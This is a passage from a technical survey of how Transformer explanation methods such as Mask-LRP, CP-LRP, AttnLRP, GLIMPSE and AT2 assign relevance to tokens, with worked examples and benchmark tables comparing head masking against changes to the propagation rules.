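Dropping only head 3 ranks [SEP] above "charming". The scores, 0.8 and 1.2, are the same as those the positive-only rule produced without a mask, so the mask introduces the error it was meant to remove. Dropping only head 2 is worse, because the remaining contributions add up to −1 and rescaling them to +2 reverses both signs, which turns "charming" into evidence against "positive".

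Such a partial mask could easily arise in practice. Suppose head 2 attends to the next token 85% of the time and head 3 does so 75%, so only head 2 counts as positional. Both could still attend from [CLS] to [SEP] in this review, because the labels describe what a head usually does across a dataset.

Mask-LRP uses the positive-only rule, which gives head 3 no relevance, so dropping that head leaves the scores at 0.8 and 1.2. Dropping head 2 gives "charming" the full 2 and removes the error. In this example, the mask helps only because the rule had already discarded the −3 that would have cancelled the +3.

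Mask-LRP predicted the effect of removing words better than the methods it was compared with, with an advantage over GAE of 0.004 to 0.030 in AOPC. Defenders of masking can argue that this makes its explanations useful, and it does for a user who only wants to know which words to change. But the result justifies Mask-LRP only as a way of ranking tokens. To claim that the masked heads had been corrupting the explanation, one would have to know what those heads contributed.

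Masking would also be easier to defend without the rescaling. In the third row of the table, the scores 2 and 3 correctly describe what heads 1 and 2 contributed, and are misleading only as an account of the whole logit. Reporting the remaining −3 as "other heads" would conserve the total and show how much the mask had hidden.

### Later ways of choosing heads

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) comes close to a replication because it includes Mask-LRP among 13 baselines for a new explanation method. The comparison used BERT classifiers and measured how well the highest-ranked tokens matched the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. The mask brought no visible benefit, since GAE and Mask-LRP had the same token-F1, 0.350 on SST-2 and 0.391 on HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts.

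This is only weak evidence against Mask-LRP. The metric measures agreement with people and uses only the top three tokens on SST-2 and the top nine on HateXplain, so it misses smaller changes in the ranking. Mihaila also describes the method as masking "non-informative attention heads (e.g., syntactic or positional heads)", the heads that Song and colleagues keep. If the implementation followed that description, it tested the opposite mask.

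Mihaila's own method replaces fixed rules with a small neural network. For each token, the network receives the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the twelve heads of BERT's last block, which gives 24 numbers. It learns which combinations of these numbers indicate an important word from examples in which people marked the important words. On SST-2 it reached a token-F1 of 0.398 after training only on two other tasks. Because it learns from human judgement, it favours heads that point to words people find important, and the classifier may rely on different heads.

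Other researchers weight heads by their effect on the output. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for models that combine images and text, starts from the same product of gradient and attention as GAE but replaces the plain average over heads with the weights

$$w_h=\text{softmax}_h\!\left(\frac1\lambda\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}\big(g^h_{ij}A^h_{ij}\big)^+}{\sum_{i,j}\big(g^h_{ij}\big)^+}\right),$$

where $g^h$ is the gradient of the attention map $A^h$ and λ controls how strongly the weights favour the leading heads. The fraction is large when a head concentrates its attention where the gradient is positive. Nobody has to name the head's function, and the weights can change from one input to the next.

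But the fraction does not measure how much a head matters. Suppose one head has a gradient of 5 on "charming" and puts 0.8 of its attention there, while another has a gradient of 0.1 on [SEP] and puts 0.9 of its attention there. If all the other gradients are zero, the fractions are 0.8 and 0.9, so the second head gets the larger weight. Its scores stay small only because the map still contains the gradient.

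Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure the usefulness of heads by experiment. Their method, AT2, explains which parts of a text led a language model to its response. It removes random parts of many training texts, records how the probability of the response changes, and learns one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ per head that makes the attention weights predict these changes. The score of a passage $s_i$ in a new text is then

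$$\tau_i=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s_i),$$

where $a_{lh}(s_i)$ is the head's attention to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the response. A head with a coefficient near zero is practically masked, but because its attention failed to predict the effect of removing text and not because its function has no name.

An example with the language model Phi-3.5-mini shows why some attention heads are more useful than others. When asked for a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report, the model listed distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to these three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated passages. Averaging the heads would mix the three patterns.

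Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 matched methods that repeatedly remove parts of each new text, with a fraction of the computation, and that it worked even where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. Training and evaluation both rely on removing text, which favours AT2. But in a more practical test on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, deleting the passages that AT2 ranked as unimportant improved the models' answers.

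## Errors that come from the propagation rules themselves

Song and colleagues changed which heads' relevance counted, using the same propagation rule throughout. Other researchers have kept every head and changed the rules, arguing that the rules handle attention, normalisation or position incorrectly and so produce wrong token scores no matter which tokens the heads attend to. If they are right, masking heads does not fix the underlying cause of these errors.

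### How gradient times input distorts the total

Ali and colleagues started from gradient times input and looked for the components where the total relevance changes. For one attending token, let $p_i$ be its attention weights, $z_i$ the attention logits and $x_i$ the vectors that the head averages, so that $y=\sum_i p_i x_i$. (The value matrix is a linear layer, so it can be left for a separate step.)

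Each $x_i$ affects the output in two ways. With the weights held fixed, the gradient-times-input scores add up to the relevance of $y$, as they should. But $x_i$ also changes the weights. Raising the logit $z_i$ moves the output by $p_i(x_i-y)$ per unit. Without biases, $z_i$ is proportional to $x_i$, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives $z_i$ times that movement. Summed over the tokens, this adds

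$$\sum_i p_i z_i\,(x_i-y)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}=\text{Cov}_p(z,x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

The logits are also proportional to the vector of the attending token, $x'$, which adds the same amount again:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)+R(x')=R(y)+2\,\text{Cov}_p(z,x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

In the earlier example "charming but overlong", the covariance is about 1.65. Doubling it gives the surplus of about 3.3 that raised the total from 2 to 5.3. Ali and colleagues state the equation for logits and vectors with a mean of zero, but it holds without that assumption because a covariance already subtracts the means.

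LayerNorm has the opposite effect and removes almost all the relevance. But scores with the wrong total can still rank the inputs well. In the digit model, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was far from the logit, yet when Ali and colleagues restored the input in order of relevance, gradient times input scored 0.942, compared with 0.948 for their own rules. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum while the most important inputs still rank first.

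### Which of the two corrections helps

The difference was larger for text. The next table shows the results of the same restoration test, where higher is better.

| Dataset | GAE | Gradient times input | Attention rule only | LayerNorm rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.872 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets: emotion | 0.675 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets: hate | 0.762 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
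| Tweets: sentiment | 0.611 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Meld-S, dialogue sentiment | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
| Semaine, dialogue emotion | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

Averaged over these datasets and SST-2, both rules together raise the score from 0.709 to 0.770. The LayerNorm rule alone raises it to 0.763, which accounts for 89% of the gain. The attention rule alone raises it to 0.721, but on IMDB it makes the explanation slightly worse than no correction.

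Ali and colleagues also replaced tokens in order of increasing absolute relevance and measured how far the logits moved, where less movement is better. Using the attention and LayerNorm rules together gave the best results on all seven text datasets. The attention rule alone did worse than gradient times input on tweet sentiment and Meld-S. It helped more on SST-2, where adding it to the LayerNorm rule lowered the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

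This is good evidence that propagation rules can spoil a token ranking, because the model and its heads are the same in every column. It is weaker evidence about attention, since most of the improvement comes from a component with no attention pattern, so no choice of heads could have produced it. The models also differ from the BERT classifiers in the masking experiments. Ali and colleagues took the word embeddings from BERT and trained the classifiers themselves, and the SST-2 model reached only 81.3% accuracy.

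One of their heatmaps concerns attention to a seemingly irrelevant word. In a positive review from SST-2, average attention in the last block focused on the name "eastwood". LRP with the attention rule, without masking any head, gave the name little relevance and highlighted words that express praise more generally. However, a single heatmap cannot show whether the name mattered to the model.

### What CP-LRP leaves out

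Achtibat and colleagues argue that CP-LRP is less faithful because it gives no relevance to the queries and keys. CP-LRP does conserve total relevance, so their objection is to where that relevance goes.

The methods were compared on larger language models. For LLaMA 2-7b, the measure was the area between the two removal curves, where a larger area is better. For question answering on SQuAD v2, the measures were how often the highest-scoring token lay in the answer and how well all tokens with positive relevance overlapped with the answer.

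| Model and test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB: area | 1.72 | 2.50 | 1.61 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia: area | 7.85 | 10.93 | 9.79 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2: top token in answer | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2: overlap | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2: top token in answer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2: overlap | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

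AttnLRP beats CP-LRP in every row. On LLaMA 2 the gaps are far larger than the reported uncertainties, which are at most 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia. Like Precision@20 in the masking experiments, the question-answering scores are less informative about faithfulness. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the test's assumption is not entirely accurate and use it only to identify a trend.

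The results do not show that the softmax inside the attention heads explains the difference. Mixtral also uses a softmax to choose among feed-forward networks called experts, and each expert multiplies two signals that both depend on the text. Achtibat and colleagues link AttnLRP's large advantage on Mixtral to these extra components. On Flan-T5-XL, which they describe as having only standard attention layers, the advantage is only 0.03 for the top token and 0.01 for the overlap. LLaMA 2 has no experts, but its feed-forward networks also multiply two signals.

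The image results support the same conclusion. On ViT, switching the linear layers from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised CP-LRP's score by 3.53, from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, which also propagates relevance through the attention weights, scored 6.19 with the γ-rule, only 0.13 higher.

The Mount Everest example is the closest to the problem of irrelevant attention. CP-LRP assigned a lot of relevance to the special token at the start of the text and some to words such as "attracts" and "Context". AttnLRP gave the highest score to the correct number in the passage and gave those words little or negative relevance. Achtibat and colleagues attribute CP-LRP's result to its propagation rule, while Song and colleagues would probably attribute it to a head that attends to the start token. As with ALTI-Logit's high score for the first token, only removing that token's contribution would show whether CP-LRP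 was wrong.

### Why the softmax rule may add error

You et al. instead conclude from tests on BERT-base that propagating relevance through the softmax is a major source of error. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB, it was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. Attention rollout scored 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB.

Both studies test on IMDB but get opposite results. The area between the removal curves favours AttnLRP for LLaMA 2 and CP-LRP for BERT. The difference in models must explain part of this, but the choice of test also matters, because the grammatical-subject benchmark favoured AttnLRP on BERT as well.

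Besides treating the softmax differently from AttnLRP, CP-LRP gives the values all the relevance of the product of attention weights and values, instead of half. You et al. acknowledge that the comparison includes both changes. A version that gave the values half the relevance and discarded the other half would help separate the two changes, because it would skip the softmax but keep the equal split.

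You et al. offer two reasons why the softmax could cause errors. One is the structural bias of uniform attention described earlier. Suppose a head attends to four tokens, each with a logit of 0 and a value of 4. Each weight is ¼ and the output is 4. Blocking any one token raises the other weights to ⅓ but leaves the output at 4, so every leave-one-out score is zero.

CP-LRP assigns each token a relevance of 1. AttnLRP assigns each only 0.5, because the half that goes through the attention weights disappears when attention is uniform. Removing any of these tokens changes nothing, yet both methods assign them relevance, and CP-LRP assigns twice as much. This kind of uniform attention therefore cannot explain why CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out. Achtibat and colleagues can argue that the missing half favours AttnLRP, because that relevance belongs to the softmax's default output.

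The other reason applies more directly to AttnLRP. Its softmax rule uses a straight-line approximation around the current logits, and You and colleagues argue that this works badly when the logits are large but similar. Take a head with two tokens, whose values are 4 and 0 and whose logits are both $c$. The weights are ½ each and the output is 2 for any $c$. The rules give

$$R_1=1+\frac c4,\qquad R_2=-\frac c4 .$$

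| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2 | −2 |
| CP-LRP | 2 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, $c=0$ | 1 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, $c=4$ | 2 | −1 |
| AttnLRP, $c=40$ | 11 | −10 |

The second token takes attention away from the first, as [SEP] did in the earlier example. CP-LRP misses this effect, while AttnLRP can detect it but may exaggerate it by any amount. This example assumes that the common logit $c$ comes from something both tokens' vectors share. If $c$ comes from the key layer's bias instead, the bias absorbs the extra relevance and the tokens keep scores of 1 and 0.

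### In which blocks the errors arise

To locate the problem, You and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants in some of BERT's blocks and used AttnLRP in the rest. The table gives some of their results, where "Gap" is the difference between the two removal curves.

| Blocks with constant attention weights | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
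| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You et al. report that on SST, the largest gains in correlation come from the middle and late blocks. Changing only blocks 7 to 12 gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than changing all twelve. Propagating relevance through the softmax may therefore be harmless in the early blocks.

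IMDB does not fit this pattern as well. Changing blocks 1 to 9 raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but changing only blocks 10 to 12 lowers it to 0.21. The same late change improves the gap between the removal curves from 6.36 to 6.72, so the two tests give conflicting results on whether the softmax rule is harmful in the last blocks. One reason may be that You and colleagues removed single tokens for the correlation but groups of 16 for the IMDB curves.

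AttnLRP's small lead in the gap on SST also deserves little weight. Changing a single block gives a gap between 0.74 and 0.93, depending on the block, with no clear trend from early to late blocks. Changing block 1 along with blocks 2 to 12 lowers the gap from 0.98 to 0.79.

The change in correlation on SST is much larger and steadier, so a new rule can more than double agreement with leave-one-out without dropping any head. But You and colleagues tested only BERT on these two datasets, and caution that their results may not carry over to other architectures.

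### The same function with different scores

You and colleagues make a separate objection to AttnLRP's equal split. A program can compute the product of three numbers in more than one order. With 2, 3 and 4 the result is always 24, but the relevance depends on the grouping:

| Computation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

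In the upper row, the rule gives half of the relevance to the 4 and half to the product 2 × 3, then splits the second half again. Setting any of the three numbers to zero makes the whole product zero, so leave-one-out gives 24 to each number in both cases.

AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Earlier researchers had shown that LRP violates it for other components, such as rearranged activation functions, and You et al. extended the finding to the products inside attention.

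The rule of Achtibat and colleagues also covers products of more than two factors, giving each of $N$ factors a share of $1/N$. When applied to all three numbers at once, it assigns 8 to each, however they are grouped. The inconsistency comes from applying the rule to two factors at a time.

When a rule splits relevance equally between the two factors of each product, the result can depend on how the products are grouped. In linear attention, a variant without the softmax, a program can compute either $(QK^{\top})V$ or $Q(K^{\top}V)$ and get the same prediction. Each term of the result multiplies a query entry from the attending token by a key entry and a value entry from the attended token. With the first grouping, the value receives ½ of the term's relevance and the query and key ¼ each, so the attended token gets ¾. With the second, the query receives ½ and the key and value ¼ each, so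 the attended token gets ½. The choice of grouping can therefore move a quarter of the relevance from one token to another. Splitting the relevance equally among all three factors would give the attended token ⅔.

You et al. confirmed the effect in a small linear-attention network that classifies handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and treated each one as a sequence of 196 inputs. Two versions of the network had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, and both classified 85% of the digits correctly.

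| Method | Correlation between the two versions | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a reference input and the actual one, is implementation invariant by design. Its negative correlation shows that implementation invariance does not make a method faithful. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out is close to zero for both versions, which is a bigger problem than the disagreement between them. The network has no softmax, so the softmax rule cannot be responsible.

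This test did not include CP-LRP, which would not obviously do better. If CP-LRP treats $QK^{\top}$ as the constant, the values receive all the relevance. If the factors are grouped the other way, the analyst has to choose again which one to hold constant.

Standard attention puts a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. You et al. acknowledge this and claim only that standard attention may also violate the requirement. Their results therefore do not show that regrouping distorts the token scores of an ordinary BERT classifier. They suggest a possible remedy, deriving one rule for a larger part of the attention block instead of one for each operation, but leave this to future work.

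The question also matters in practice because software can now apply LRP to a model automatically. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of operations that a deep-learning library records during the forward pass. It annotates each operation with the information LRP needs, then moves backwards from the output. Normally it processes an operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. Otherwise it can pass back a placeholder, called a promise, that stores how to compute the operation and distribute its relevance later.

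This should make it easier to use LRP on new architectures, but it doesn't settle whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP has the better rule for attention. If the two ways of computing linear attention produce different computation graphs, a tool that splits each product separately will still give different scores.

### Relevance that belongs to a position

*Revisiting LRP* attributes the errors to a different omission, arguing that LRP explanations of Transformers drop the relevance that belongs to the position encodings. It treats each input as a pair of a token and its position, so "charming" as the fourth word is a different input from "charming" as the tenth.

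BERT's input vector is a sum that includes a word embedding and a positional embedding, so the ε-rule divides the relevance of each entry between them, as it does at a residual connection. An explanation that reports only the word embedding's share omits the relevance assigned to position.

Some implementations keep this relevance, as Ali and colleagues did in their conservation test by using as inputs the vectors that already include the positions. The total relevance was therefore complete, but their scores could not show how much of a token's relevance came from its position.

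The omission can change a ranking. Suppose the scores in a review are as follows:

| | Word | Position | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "charming" | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| "a" | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The word scores rank "charming" first, and the pair scores rank "a" first. The ranking that better predicts the model's behaviour depends on how someone changes the input. Replacing "a" with a mask token keeps its positional embedding, so the word score better predicts the effect. Preventing the heads from attending to "a" removes both the word and its position, which matches the pair score. Deleting "a" from the text also moves every later word to a new position.

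*Revisiting LRP* measured the positional share of relevance in DeiT and found that the omitted part can be substantial in image models. These measurements do not carry over directly to text, where word order plays a different role. A large share alone also does not show that including it improves the ranking of the words.

Mask-LRP keeps positional heads, but this does not necessarily preserve positional relevance. A head that always attends to the previous token depends on positions to select it, but the information it passes on may be entirely about the word there. In "a charming", such a head could move information from "a" to "charming". CP-LRP would assign the head's relevance to the value vector at "a" and none to the queries and keys, through which the positions determined the attention, so keeping the head would not recover the positional relevance. A head without any fixed pattern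 can also pass on a positional embedding through its values, and masking that head would remove positional relevance.

LLaMA raises a further difficulty because it encodes position by rotating the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, instead of adding positional embeddings. CP-LRP sends no relevance to the queries and keys. AttnLRP does, but if it treats the rotation as a fixed matrix, it passes all of that relevance back to the token's vector and none to the position. Dividing the relevance between them would require a rule that treats the rotation itself as an input.

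### What masking would show under better rules

The two diagnoses predict different results for the direct test of masking described in the last section, if someone runs it under CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

If irrelevant attention causes the distortion, dropping the unlabelled heads should make the token scores more faithful under both rules. It should also help more than dropping the same number of heads at random, and dropping the syntactic and positional heads should make the scores worse.

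If the rules are the main cause, most of the improvement should come from changing them while keeping every head. Masking should help much less once the rules are better, and it could even do harm, as dropping head 3 did in the three-head example. If masking helps under AttnLRP but not under CP-LRP, that would suggest that the softmax rule is responsible, since both variants keep the same heads and treat LayerNorm the same way.

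The experiment would be easy to run because, in the modified-gradient version of LRP, detaching a head's output removes its relevance without changing the prediction. Repeating the test block by block would also be useful, because the syntactic heads that Song and colleagues keep are mostly in the later blocks, where You and colleagues found most of the softmax error on SST.

The main studies did not test head masking together with CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Song and colleagues masked heads but used neither method, while Ali, Achtibat, You and their colleagues compared propagation rules with all the heads included. The gains from masking and from new rules are compatible, but neither shows how much masking would add to CP-LRP or AttnLRP.
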